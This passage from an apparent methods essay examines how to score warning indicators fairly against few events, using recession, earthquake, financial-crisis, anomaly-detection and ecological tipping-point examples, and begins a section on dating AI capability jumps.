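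Some of the credited hits are doubtful. The 2019 inversion preceded the 2020 recession, but a pandemic caused that recession. Haubrich (2020), in *Does the Yield Curve Predict Output?*, calls 1990 a close call because whether the curve inverted beforehand depends on how one averages the interest rates. The recessions of January 1980 and July 1981 began only 18 months apart, so they may belong to one episode. The 1966 false positive is also disputed, since Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz counted that year as the start of a recession.

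Some analysts wait for the curve to return to its normal slope after an inversion, but this signal has a much worse record than the inversion itself. BMO, a Canadian bank, found that the gap between ten-year and three-month rates had returned to normal before only three of the nine recessions preceding the pandemic.

The inversion that began in late 2022 was long and deep, but no recession had followed by late 2026. The most recent recession identified by the NBER began in February 2020. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*), and the Cleveland Fed's model estimated a 10.6% probability of a recession a year ahead. Even if an analyst allows two years from the end of the inversion, that period ends in late 2026.

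Canada and Germany had similar false alarms. Econbrowser's *The Canadian Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026) reports that a model fitted to pre-pandemic Canadian data would have predicted a recession for 2024, after missing the one in 2008. In Germany the curve inverted in December 2022 and implied a 70% chance of recession, according to Econbrowser's *What Did the German Term Spread Predict for 2024?* (2026). Some economists say Germany had a recession in 2023–24, but the bodies that usually date German recessions have not declared one. Central banks in all three places were raising interest rates against the same worldwide inflation, so the three false alarms are closer to one independent failure than to three.

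That failure had a large effect on fitted models. Chinn (2026), in *The Term Spread As Recession Predictor, Post-2024*, estimated recession probabilities from the slope of the yield curve and the short-term interest rate. With data up to 2018 and an alarm threshold of 33%, the model catches every recession since 1960 except the pandemic one, and gives a false alarm for 2024. Refitting it to data up to August 2026 adds two unusual episodes, the pandemic and the missing recession. These are enough to make the model miss the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09, and it still gives the false alarm.

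One possible fix is to add the share of income that borrowers spend on debt payments to the model. Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026) describes work in which Menzie Chinn and Laurent Ferrara found that this removes the American false alarm and raises a measure of the model's fit from 0.26 to 0.57. It also removes the German false alarm, but not the Canadian one. Chinn and Ferrara chose this addition after the failure they wanted to explain, so it still needs to be tested on new recessions.

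Chance is also a reasonable explanation for the failure. By the Cleveland Fed's count, eight of the first ten alarms were right, so another false one was likely eventually. The latest alarm brings the record to eight of 11, or 73%, with an exact interval from 39% to 94%. Since a recession begins every 75 months on average, an alarm with no predictive value would precede one within two years about 32% of the time, and eight or more of 11 such alarms would be right about 0.7% of the time. Before adjusting for the selection of this indicator from many, the record is fairly good evidence that recessions are more likely after an inversion, but much weaker evidence that one is nearly certain to follow.

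The record shrinks further, to four recessions, if it includes only those after Campbell Harvey's first paper on the subject, in 1988. An inversion preceded each, which gives a lower limit of 40% for the hit rate. Leaving out the pandemic recession reduces the limit to 29%. Haubrich notes that Harvey's own 1989 model did not predict a recession for 1990 despite an inversion the year before. Leaving out the 1990 recession as well leaves only those of 2001 and 2007 and reduces the limit to 16%.

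### Can a known mechanism make up for a short record?

An indicator with a well-understood mechanism may deserve trust after only a few events. People likewise trust a smoke detector that has never gone off for a real fire in their home, because they know roughly how it works and manufacturers have tested thousands like it.

A plausible mechanism links the yield curve to recessions. The San Francisco Fed's *Current Recession Risk According to the Yield Curve* (2022) explains that when the outlook worsens, investors expect the central bank to cut interest rates, which lowers long-term rates relative to short-term ones. The San Francisco Fed's 2018 article adds that banks borrow at short-term rates and lend at long-term rates, so a flatter curve cuts their profits and may lead them to lend less. But the article also says that the exact mechanism is difficult to pinpoint. Long-term rates also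 include a premium for the risk of holding long bonds. Haubrich describes *Why does the yield-curve slope predict recessions?* (Benzoni, Chyruk and Kelley, 2018), which found that a fall in this premium can raise or lower the probability of a recession, depending on which part of it falls. If that is right, some inversions do not signal a higher risk of recession.

There are also grounds for a sceptical prior. In the Harvard Gazette's *Are we headed toward recession?* (2026), the economic historian Tyler Goodspeed cites a study of 132 recessions in Britain and the United States since 1700 and says that recessions are not predictable. Goodspeed was mainly arguing against the idea that excesses in a boom predict the bust, so the finding bears less directly on interest rates.

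A Bayesian calculation shows how much the prior matters. Suppose a believer in the mechanism starts with a prior equivalent to having seen ten alarms, nine of them right. A sceptic's prior is equivalent to ten alarms with three right, close to the 32% expected from an indicator with no predictive value. These priors are Beta(9, 1) for the believer and Beta(3, 7) for the sceptic. Each adds the observed alarms to the imagined ones, so after r right alarms out of n, the believer's probability that the next alarm will be right is (9 + r)/(10 + n), and the sceptic's is (3 + r)/(10 + n).

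| Alarms observed | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 30% |
| 2 of 2 right | 92% | 42% |
| 4 of 5 right (US inversions since 1988) | 87% | 47% |
| 8 of 11 right (Cleveland Fed's count) | 81% | 52% |

After two successes in a row, the believer's and the sceptic's estimates are still 50 percentage points apart, so the believer's confidence comes almost entirely from the prior. The full yield-curve record narrows the gap to 29 points. Narrowing it to within ten points would take 50 alarms, or about 270 years at the rate since 1966.

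The believer may still be right, but a prior this strong needs evidence other than the alarms in the table. Someone who believes in the mechanism because inversions preceded eight recessions, and then updates on those same recessions, has counted them twice.

Separate evidence can come from testing the proposed mechanism on outcomes that can be observed more often. If inversions warn of recessions because the slope of the curve reflects the economic outlook, the slope should also help predict ordinary growth, which economists can check every quarter. Haubrich's survey finds that it often does, in the United States and several other countries, though the results vary by period. In one comparison, the slope was the best of several predictors of American growth a year ahead for 1965 to 1995, but the worst for the last ten of those years. This instability should reduce confidence that the next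 inversion will work like the earlier ones.

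## Matching alarms to events

The count of three events caught out of four depends on the rule that matches alarms to events. The rule sets how early an alarm may come, whether a single alarm month is enough, when two alarms count as one, and how to treat the months during and just after an event. These choices change both the indicator's score and the score that an alarm unrelated to the events would get.

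### How the warning window sets the chance rate

If the indicator had to be on at a fixed time before each event, such as the month before, unrelated alarms would catch at least three of the four events in the running example about 5% of the time, as calculated in the previous section. If an alarm in any of the 12 months before an event is enough, they would do so about 28% of the time, because each alarm can then catch events in more months.

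An alarm that is on from month 25 to month 36, for example, catches an event in month 26, because month 25 falls in the year before it. It also catches an event as late as month 48, because that event's preceding year starts in month 36. The alarm therefore covers 23 months. In general, an alarm of a months with a window of w months covers a + w − 1 months, as long as the alarms are far enough apart. If the alarms together cover a share q of the record, the chance of catching at least three of four events is

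4q³(1 − q) + q⁴.

The table gives this chance for four windows. The last two columns score the same record by month.

| Warning window | Events caught | Share of months covered | Chance of catching at least three | Hit rate by month | Precision by month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 of 4 | 25% | 5% | 75% | 5% |
| 6 months | 3 of 4 | 35% | 13% | 75% | 30% |
| 12 months | 3 of 4 | 48% | 28% | 75% | 60% |
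| 24 months | 3 of 4 | 73% | 70% | 38% | 60% |

The indicator catches the same three events in every row. An analyst who looked only at events caught and precision by month would prefer a 12-month window to a one-month window, even though luck explains the catches much better with the longer window.

*Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) addresses this problem by subtracting the score expected from a random detector and dividing by the largest possible gain over that score. Applying this to the hit rate by event gives (0.75 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.67 for a one-month window, 0.52 for 12 months and 0.08 for 24 months.

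These chance rates assume that events fall at random times. With a 12-month window and the spacing from the previous section's time-shift test, 102 of the 240 possible shifts catch at least three events, so the p-value is 43% rather than 28%.

### Merging alarms and events

Scoring by month rewards long alarms, while scoring by event rewards alarms spread over many events. Suppose there are four events, and we score the 12 months before each. One indicator comes on for a single month before every event, and another stays on for all 12 months before two of them. The first has a hit rate of 8% (4/48) by month and 100% by event, while the second has a hit rate of 50% on both measures.

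Scoring by event requires a rule for when one alarm ends and another begins. Suppose each twelve-month alarm in the running example were on only in alternate months. Without merging, the record would have 30 alarms, 18 of them right. Merging alarms separated by a one-month gap would leave five, three of them right. Precision is 60% either way, but the unmerged record looks like a much larger sample.

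Flickering also makes the chance rate easy to get wrong. The indicator would be on in 30 of the 240 months, or 12.5%, and putting that share into the formula gives a 0.7% chance of catching at least three events. But with a 12-month window, each flickering alarm covers 22 months, so the five alarms cover 46% of the record and the correct chance is 25%.

Merging too much causes a different error. If the analyst merged alarms up to 24 months apart, all five would become one alarm lasting 13 years. An event occurs immediately after that alarm ends, so precision would be one out of one.

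Events need a merging rule too. Dimitrovski and colleagues counted a new outbreak of vineyard disease risk only after a minimum number of days without risk. Their test year had nine events when the minimum was three days, eight when it was five and three when it was seven. Anyone scoring AI warning indicators similarly has to decide whether two notable models released a few weeks apart count as one event or two.

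### Point adjustment in anomaly detection

Engineers use anomaly detectors to find faults in streams of sensor readings, and a single fault can last for hundreds of readings. From 2018, many researchers scored these detectors with point adjustment, which treats every reading in an anomaly as flagged if the detector flags any of them. Its supporters argued that one alert is enough for an operator to act. In the running example, point adjustment would give an indicator twelve hits if it was on in just one month of the year before an event.

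The usual score is F1, which combines precision P and hit rate R as 2PR/(P + R). Point adjustment can produce a high F1 even for a detector that flags readings at random. Suppose 5% of readings are anomalous, each anomaly lasts 300 readings, and a detector flags 1% of all readings at random. Its hit rate is 1%, its precision is 5%, and its F1 is 0.02. The chance that it flags at least one reading in a given anomaly is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%, so adjustment raises its hit rate to 95%, its precision to 83%, and its F1 to 0.89.

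*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) compared random scores with seven published methods on five standard data sets. The table gives the F1 of the random scores and of the best published method on each data set.

| Data set | Random, adjusted | Best method, adjusted | Random, unadjusted | Best method, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water treatment plant | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
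| Water distribution system | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Mars rover | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Soil moisture satellite | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Computer servers | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.53 |

With adjustment, the random scores beat all seven methods on four of the five data sets, including the Mars rover data, where the result was 0.931 to 0.927. The random scores did worst on the server data, where anomalies last only 90 readings on average and a random flag is less likely to land in one. Kim and colleagues also found that, without adjustment, most of the published methods did no better than an untrained neural network.

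One proposal gives credit for a whole anomaly only if the detector flags at least a minimum percentage of it. Across all possible minimums, a trained network averaged 0.88 on the water treatment data, and random anomaly scores averaged 0.41.

Other replacements change the unit of counting or limit the delay. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) gives an example of a detector that finds one long anomaly and raises two false alarms, yet has an adjusted precision of 0.8. Counting the anomaly once would give a precision of one in three. The benchmark also describes a rule that credits only detections made soon after an anomaly starts. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) says that this rule makes random guessing much less successful, although precision can still be unreasonably high. Where one warning during an anomaly is enough, it recommends a composite score of the hit rate by event and precision by reading.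 For the running example, this is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60/(0.75 + 0.60), or 0.67.

Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested eleven replacement scores on 250 data series using detectors with no skill. A single random run came within 10% of the best real detector on at most 11% of the series, so the replacements did fix the original problem. But when Lyu reported only the best of 41 random attempts, one popular score reached that level on 98% of the series. This score credits alerts that are merely close to an anomaly, and it hardly fell when alerts were misplaced by four times the length of a typical anomaly. A stricter score based on precision and hit rate reached that level on only 8% of the series. Generous matching therefore makes it easier for someone who tries many detectors to get a high score by luck.

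### Earthquakes and the automatic alarm

An alarm that is always on catches every earthquake, so seismologists plot misses against alarm time on a Molchan diagram. The horizontal axis shows the share of time on alarm, and the vertical axis shows the share of events missed. Random alarms fall on average along the diagonal from the top left, where the alarm never comes on, to the bottom right, where it is always on. Better forecasts fall below this diagonal. An indicator with an adjustable threshold gives one point for each setting, and the points form a curve.

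In the running example, alarms are on 25% of the time and miss 25% of events, while random alarms on for the same share of time would miss 75%. That comparison holds if the alarm has to be on in the month before the event. If any alarm in the preceding year counts, the horizontal position should be 48%, the share of months with an alarm in the preceding year, and random alarms would miss 52% of events.

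Location matters too, since most large earthquakes occur near the edges of tectonic plates. If 5% of the map produces 40% of earthquakes, a permanent alarm over that area would catch about 40% of them without any skill. Some seismologists therefore measure the alarm area by how many earthquakes it has produced in the past. Luen and Stark discuss a 1999 study that used this measure and reported predicting four of five very large earthquakes around the Pacific, with a p-value below 1%. For the p-value to be that low, the alarms could have covered at most about 22% of expected earthquakes. Luen and Stark object that the calculation ignores clustering in time.

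Clustering makes the diagonal too easy to beat. In the 1990s, Yan Kagan and Philip Stark used a harder benchmark, the automatic alarm, to assess a disputed set of Greek earthquake predictions based on electrical signals. The automatic alarm predicts another earthquake nearby after every earthquake above a set size. Stark's semiautomatic version raises each alarm only with a set probability, which an analyst can adjust to match the forecaster's total alarm time.

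Luen and Stark's 21-day, 50-kilometre rule is an automatic alarm, and its score also depends on the matching rule. The worldwide catalogue for 2000 to 2004 had 2,013 earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 or more, and 320 of them, or 16%, occurred during an alarm. Many of these were aftershocks. When Luen and Stark left out any earthquake that followed a larger one nearby within 21 days, successes fell to 85, or 4%.

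Even 85 was far more than 48, the highest count from 1,000 shuffled catalogues. The alarms covered at most 0.036% of the space and time studied, so the rule caught over 100 times as many earthquakes as alarms spread evenly over the globe would have. Much of that advantage comes from placing alarms where earthquakes happen.

The shuffling test is misleading because it keeps the alarms fixed while moving the earthquakes. If the earthquakes had come at other times, the rule would have issued different alarms. Luen and Stark recommend keeping the real earthquakes fixed and checking whether a forecaster does better than the automatic alarm.

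Some researchers instead remove aftershocks before testing, usually by deleting every smaller earthquake within a set time and distance of a larger one. This leaves a catalogue with less clustering than random events would have, and small changes to the deletion rule can change the test results.

In the running example, the automatic alarm is easy to beat. A one-year alarm after each event would catch none of the four events, because they are at least three years apart.

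### Warning windows for financial crises

Financial-crisis forecasters use long windows because they try to predict whether a crisis is coming, not its exact date. In Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart's *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (1998), when an economic indicator such as export growth passes a threshold, it signals that a crisis may occur within 24 months.

These forecasters often rank indicators by the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false-alarm rate among months with no crisis ahead divided by the hit rate by month. In the running example it is 0.125/0.75, or 0.17. A ratio of 1 or more means that signals are no more common before crises than at other times. But an indicator can have a low ratio and still miss most crises. If the indicator in the running example had been on for only one month, shortly before one of the events, its ratio would be zero, the best possible, even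 though it missed the other three events.

In *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, Edison (2000) compared indicators across 28 countries. The one with the best noise-to-signal ratio, 0.26, was how far a country's price-adjusted exchange rate had moved from its trend. But it ranked only 15th by the share of crises with at least one signal in the preceding 24 months. Long periods of overvaluation before several crises produced many good signals, but many other crises had no signal beforehand.

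Export growth did better when counted by crisis, signalling before 72% of 89 crises. Whether that beats chance depends on how the signals cluster. Export growth signals when it is in the lowest 10% of its values for that country. If those months were scattered at random, a given 24-month window would contain at least one 92% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁴). If they came in well-separated blocks of 12, there would be one block every 120 months on average, and a 24-month window could start in any of 35 months and overlap it, so the figure would be only 29% (35/120). Export growth was measured as a change over 12 months, so its signals probably came in runs, but the 72% can't be judged without knowing how long the runs were.

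The length of the window also affects comparisons between models. Bussiere and Fratzscher (2002) compared their own model with several others in *Towards a New Early Warning System of Financial Crises*. An International Monetary Fund version of Kaminsky and colleagues' model, with a 24-month window, had a precision of 30% by month. A model from the bank Credit Suisse First Boston, with a one-month window, had a precision of 6.5%. The bank's model had much lower precision mainly because its window was so short. The base rates were 16.4% for the first model and 2.7% for the second, so a signal multiplied the probability of a crisis by 1.8 in the first and 2.4 in the second.

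### Months during and after an event

Warning indicators often stay abnormal after a crisis begins. Suppose the indicator in the running example had stayed on for six months after each of the three events it caught. Precision by month falls from 60% to 46% (36 out of 78) if those 18 months count as false alarms, and stays at 60% if the analyst leaves them out. Counted by event, each longer alarm is still one correct alarm.

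The same months can distort the model that produces the alarms. Bussiere and Fratzscher call this post-crisis bias. A standard model learns to tell the months before a crisis from all other months, but those other months include both normal times and the disorder after earlier crises. They compared averages for 20 emerging economies:

| Indicator | Year before a crisis | Normal periods | Crisis and recovery | Normal and recovery combined |
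|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency overvaluation (%) | 10.7 | 0.4 | −7.5 | −1.6 |
| Short-term debt as a share of reserves (%) | 118 | 83 | 110 | 90 |
| Economic growth (%) | 3.9 | 6.0 | −0.5 | 4.4 |

Growth was about two percentage points lower before a crisis than in normal periods. But it was lower still during recoveries, and counting those as normal periods reduces the gap to half a point. A standard model could therefore overlook a useful warning sign. Including recoveries instead exaggerates the difference in overvaluation, because currencies are unusually cheap after a crisis.

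Bussiere and Fratzscher addressed this problem with a model that has three states: normal, pre-crisis and recovery. Recovery lasts until 12 months after the last month of extreme pressure on the currency. They report that this substantially reduced both false signals and missed crises. A simpler approach is to leave out the recovery period. Huynh and Uebelmesser (2022) did this with yearly data on banking crises, excluding each crisis year and the three years after it.

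Leaving months out can also remove events. Edison's method dates two Mexican currency crises to February and December 1982, so excluding the year after the first would remove the second. Leaving months out also changes the chance rate. In the running example, excluding the 12 months after each event shortens the record to 192 months and raises the share of months when the indicator is on from 25% to 31%. With a one-month window, the chance of catching at least three events by luck rises from 5% to 9%.

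### What a fair event-level report states

Dimitrovski and colleagues state most of the matching rules in their vineyard study. They aim to warn of a new period of mildew risk three to seven days ahead. An event counts as caught if at least one alert falls in that window, and alerts on consecutive days count as one episode. With only eight test events, they mainly report raw counts instead of percentages.

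It also reports the number of alerts, which can distinguish models that catch the same number of events. Two simple statistical models each caught five of the eight events. The calendar-based model gave 31 days of alerts and two false episodes, and the weather-based model gave 71 days and 15 false episodes. The study doesn't count alerts up to two days outside the window as false or report how many of these there were, so its results don't give the precision of the alert episodes.

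A fair report should let readers redo the scoring under another rule. It therefore needs the dates of all events and alarms, the shortest and longest lead times that earn credit, the rules for merging, and any months left out. It should also give the scores of random alarms and of a simple rule under the same matching. For the running example, the summary could read:

The record covers 240 months and four events, at least three years apart. An event counts as caught if the indicator was on in any of the 12 months before it. No months are left out, and alarms at least two years apart count separately. The indicator caught three of the four events (exact 95% interval 19% to 99%), each with a lead time of 12 months, and three of its five alarms were right. It was on in 25% of months, but an event would have counted as caught in 48% of months. Alarms unrelated to events would catch at least three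 of the four 28% of the time if events fell at random, and 43% if alarms and events kept their actual spacing. An alarm that stayed on for a year after each event would have caught none.

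## Indicators and thresholds chosen after the events were known

Even a complete report on one indicator doesn't show how many others the analyst tried first. Suppose an analyst has 100 useless indicators, each on 30% of the time and independent of the rest. Any one of them has a 0.3⁴, or 0.81%, chance of being on before all four events in a record. The chance that at least one of the 100 is on before all four is

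1 − (1 − 0.0081)¹⁰⁰ = 56%.

If the analyst accepts an indicator that matches at least three of the four events, finding one is practically certain, since on average about eight of the 100 will do so. A short list of events is easier to fit than a long one, so for an even chance of finding a perfect record, the analyst needs to try only eight such indicators for two events, but 86 for four and about 10,600 for eight.

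### Searching with a single indicator

An analyst with only one indicator can still search through its settings. Suppose the alarm is on whenever a numerical indicator is above a threshold, and the analyst checks the reading at a fixed time before each of four events. If the indicator is useless, these four readings are random draws from all its readings. Catching two events is significant at the 5% level if the alarm is on at most 9.8% of the time. The limit rises to 25% for catching three events and 47% for catching all four. An analyst who fixes the threshold in advance gets a significant result by luck at most 5% of the time, while one who picks the most favourable threshold after seeing the four readings gets one about 14% of the time.

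Three possible lead times and three definitions of the event would give nine versions of the test, each with its own best threshold. If the nine were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 75%. Because they overlap, the actual chance is between 14% and 75%.

*Forking paths in financial economics* (2024) contrasts studies that test many hypotheses in one way with studies that test one hypothesis in many ways. Readers can easily miss a search through settings because only one indicator appears in the published result.

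### Correcting for the search

The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of candidates. The best of 100 indicators then has a p-value of 0.81 instead of 0.0081. In the running example, the chance of catching at least three of the four events by luck was 5.1%, which would become 51% if the indicator was the best of ten.

This correction is hard to satisfy when events are few. An alarm that is on 30% of the time must catch three events out of three to reach the 5% level if it was the only candidate tested, seven out of seven if it was the best of 100, and nine out of nine if it was the best of 1,000. At one event every five years, collecting that many events takes 15, 35 and 45 years. Even an indicator with a true hit rate of 90% will probably miss at least one of seven events.

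Bonferroni is also too strict when the candidates resemble one another, as economic indicators often do. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, proposed a bootstrap test for this situation. Data snooping means using the same data more than once to choose or test a model, which is hard to avoid when there is only one history to study. The analyst calculates each rule's gain over a benchmark at every date. The null hypothesis is that no rule truly beats the benchmark. The analyst then builds many artificial records by drawing blocks of dates at random, using the same dates for every rule to preserve the similarities between rules. For each artificial record, the analyst subtracts every rule's real average gain from its artificial one and notes the largest difference. The p-value is the share of artificial records in which this difference is at least as large as the best rule's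 real average gain.

In *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1999) expanded an earlier study's 26 trading rules to 7,846 and applied the test to them, using 100 years of daily American share prices. Some rules pass the test, and in *Profitability of simple technical trading rules of Chinese stock exchange indexes* (2015), the best ones still beat buying and holding shares. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) describes a later stepwise version that identifies every rule that beats the benchmark, instead of testing only the best one.

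Daily prices provide thousands of observations to resample, but with only four events, the time-shift test is easier to adapt. The analyst shifts the events in time, scores every candidate indicator against them, and records the best score at each shift. The p-value is the share of shifts at which this score is at least as good as the best score on the actual dates.

All these corrections require a full list of candidates. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) points out that researchers often don't know how many rules they have tried, partly because modern software adapts its search as it runs. An analyst who picks one indicator after years of reading about past recessions has also searched through candidates, but has no list of them.

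### Trends in rolling windows

When a theory specifies in advance what to look for, researchers should have less room to search. According to the theory of critical slowing down, for example, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point, where it would shift abruptly to another state. Researchers have looked for this slowing in lakes, animal populations and ocean currents.

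Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, set out the standard model. If y is the system's distance from equilibrium, then

dy = −αy dt + σ dW,

where α is the rate of recovery and σ dW stands for random shocks. Readings taken a time Δ apart have a lag-1 autocorrelation of e^(−αΔ), and the variance of y is σ²/(2α). As α falls towards zero, autocorrelation rises towards 1 and variance grows without limit. If α falls from 1 to 0.1 per month, for example, the autocorrelation of monthly readings rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and their variance grows tenfold.

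Analysts usually estimate both quantities in a rolling window, which moves forward one reading at a time. A common default is a window half as long as the record (Laitinen and Lahti, 2022, *Probabilistic Multivariate Early Warning Signals*). A record of 200 readings then gives 101 windows, but only two that don't overlap.

Analysts measure the trend in these estimates with Kendall's τ (tau), the share of pairs in which the later estimate is higher minus the share in which it is lower. It runs from −1 to 1. If the 101 estimates were independent, any τ above about 0.13 would be significant at the 5% level. But neighbouring windows share all but one reading, so the estimates drift slowly up or down and often produce a large τ by chance.

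Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2020), in *Practical Guide of Using Kendall's τ*, measured the effect of window length on τ in 400 simulated records of a harvested population under constant conditions. The same value of τ was at the 90th percentile when the window was 5% of the record, but only at the 60th when the window was half the record.

Surrogate data provide a fairer comparison. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, demonstrated the method on a simulated population slowly driven to collapse. They removed the long-term trend, fitted a model with constant properties to what remained, and used it to generate 1,000 artificial records. They then calculated τ for each record, using the same windows as for the original. Autocorrelation in the original had a τ of 0.944 and a p-value of at most 0.001. The p-value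 was 0.073 for standard deviation and 0.8 for skewness, a measure of how lopsided the readings are. Only one of the three indicators was therefore significant at the 5% level, even though the system was about to tip.

Dakos and colleagues repeated the calculation for nearly 500 combinations of window length and smoothing, and showed all the results. An analyst who reported only the strongest trend would have to run the same search on every surrogate. The surrogates must also resemble the real data in everything but the trend, and researchers disagree about how to achieve this. Du Plessis and colleagues note that one popular method may be unsuitable for records with gaps.

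Anyone monitoring a system in real time also repeats the test with each new reading, which raises the chance of at least one false alarm. *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (2026) accounts for this by taking the highest test statistic reached at any point in each surrogate record and setting the alarm threshold at the level that only 5% of these maxima exceed.

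A small p-value only shows that a model with constant properties is unlikely to produce such a trend. As Chen and colleagues warn, a p-value of 0.1% doesn't mean that the chance of a transition is 99.9%.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

Researchers often test warning signals on systems that they already know collapsed. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this to a Californian criminal case from the 1960s. An expert witness calculated that a randomly chosen person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the lower courts convicted someone who matched. But in a city of millions, several innocent people may match, so the chance that a matching person is innocent can be far higher than that. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction.

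A similar confusion arises with warning signals. Suppose 1% of systems collapse, and a signal appears in 60% of those about to collapse and 20% of the rest. Then only about 3% of systems with the signal will collapse, by the precision formula in the first section.

Boettiger and Hastings showed that selecting collapsed systems can also create the signal. They simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. They kept conditions constant, so the population never approached a tipping point, but chance alone could still wipe it out. In the 266 simulations where this happened, variance and autocorrelation tended to have a higher τ in the period just before the collapse than in simulations chosen at random.

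A stable population can collapse by chance only through a rapid series of losses. A window that ends just before the collapse includes much of that series, which increases the variance and makes neighbouring readings more alike. Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a model that estimates whether a system is losing stability. It gave no false warnings in the 266 cases, but they cautioned that such models may not be immune to the problem.

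The ecologist J. M. Drake replied that this pattern might help forecast collapses that happen by chance. Boettiger and Hastings (2013) disagreed in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*. They simulated a system with only one stable state, so it could not tip, and selected the runs in which it strayed unusually far from that state. The τ values were again unusually high. The pattern therefore comes before any large deviation, and most systems that stray from a stable state are pulled back. Simulations in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* also showed no consistent warning before transitions caused by strong but constant noise.

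### Including the systems that survived

Repeated experiments avoid this selection because researchers can include every run, whether or not it ends in collapse. With observational data, the nearest equivalent is to also test the indicator on systems that did not collapse. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) found that some classes of systems always show these warning signals but never undergo a critical transition.

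Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues analysed temperatures in ten honeybee hives, five of which collapsed after a mite infestation (*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, 2026). They scored each indicator by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a collapsing hive above a surviving one, so a useless indicator averages 0.5. With daily data, the AUC was 0.32 for the trend in variance and 0.48 for the trend in autocorrelation. A fall in average temperature did best, with an AUC of 0.66 on more frequent readings. But with one score per hive and only five hives in each group, the AUC of a useless indicator has a standard deviation of about 0.19.

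Proverbio and colleagues then chose an alarm threshold for average temperature using the same ten hives and called the analysis exploratory. On the daily data, this threshold produced alarms in three of the five hives that collapsed and in all five that survived.

In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) used a larger sample, plankton records from nine lakes. They tested indicators on 44 series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not. To give each method its best chance, they chose the data preparation that worked best on lakes known to have shifted. Most indicators still did no better than chance. In monthly data, one version of a neural network correctly classified 92% of the series that led up to a transition but only 20% of those that did not, so it predicted a transition for most series whether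 or not one followed. The 44 series also appear to come from only four transitions, so the hit rates are less certain than they would be with 44 independent series.

### Freezing the rule

An analyst who chooses a rule before the events happen doesn't need to correct for the search that produced it. A rule frozen in this way specifies the data source, threshold, event definition, matching rules and forecast horizon.

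Suppose the best of 100 candidate indicators is on 30% of the time and was on for all four past events. With the Bonferroni correction, it needs seven out of seven, so it must also be on for the next three. If the analyst instead freezes the rule and scores only later events, three out of three is enough, with a p-value of 2.7%. Both methods require three more events, but the second works even if nobody knows how many candidates there were.

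A frozen threshold can still be a poor one. An analyst can reduce the risk of fitting it to past events by choosing it without looking at them, for example by setting it so that the alarm is on 25% of the time. The analyst could also base it on how much harm false alarms and misses cause.

Publicly registering a rule, by publishing a dated copy, lets others check that it hasn't changed. It doesn't prevent people from selecting the successful rules from the register afterward. If 100 people each register a useless and independent rule that is on 30% of the time, there is a 94% chance that at least one will have a perfect record after three events. The people who maintain a register should therefore score every entry, including those that their authors no longer mention.

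Analysts should also record the indicators, thresholds and event definitions they dropped. They can then count the candidates, as the corrections require, and test their choice of indicator. If the dropped indicators do as well on later events as the chosen one, the choice probably involved little skill.

A rule that looks fixed in advance can still use information from later events. Many smoothing methods calculate each point from readings on both sides of it, so a smoothed value from just before an event may reflect the event itself. Scaling an indicator by its highest value in the whole record causes the same problem. In a fair test, the analyst recalculates everything at each date using only the data available then. For economic indicators, that means using the figures first published, since statistical agencies often revise them later.

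Choosing where to end the record can also leak information. Dakos and colleagues ended theirs just before the collapse, which was reasonable for a demonstration. A forecaster wouldn't have known when to stop and would have had to run the test at many other dates, each with a risk of a false alarm.

Overlapping windows cause data leakage at the freezing date. In the running example, the outcomes of the last 12 readings depend partly on months 241 to 252. An analyst who chooses a rule using the outcomes of all 240 readings has therefore already used those 12 months and can't count them as a test.

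People can also change the rule or its scoring after a miss. Whoever decides whether a borderline event counts shouldn't know whether the alarm was on. Any revised rule, such as the yield-curve model with debt payments added, needs a track record that starts from zero.

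## How many separate jumps the AI record contains

To score a warning indicator for AI progress, an analyst needs a dated list of capability jumps, and the length of that list depends on the definition. A jump can be a one-off rise above the trend or a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Let y be the best score any AI model has reached by time t, and T the date of the jump. If S is 0 before T and 1 afterwards, then

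y = a + bt + cS + d(t − T)S.

If the old rate of progress is b, a one-off rise of c puts AI ahead of the old trend by a fixed c/b years. A change of d in the rate makes no difference on the day it happens, but the lead over the old trend then keeps growing.

Most of the evidence comes from two measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The task time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and three hours for GPT-5. Analysts plot the logarithm of the horizon, so exponential growth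 appears as a straight line.

### Counting one-off rises

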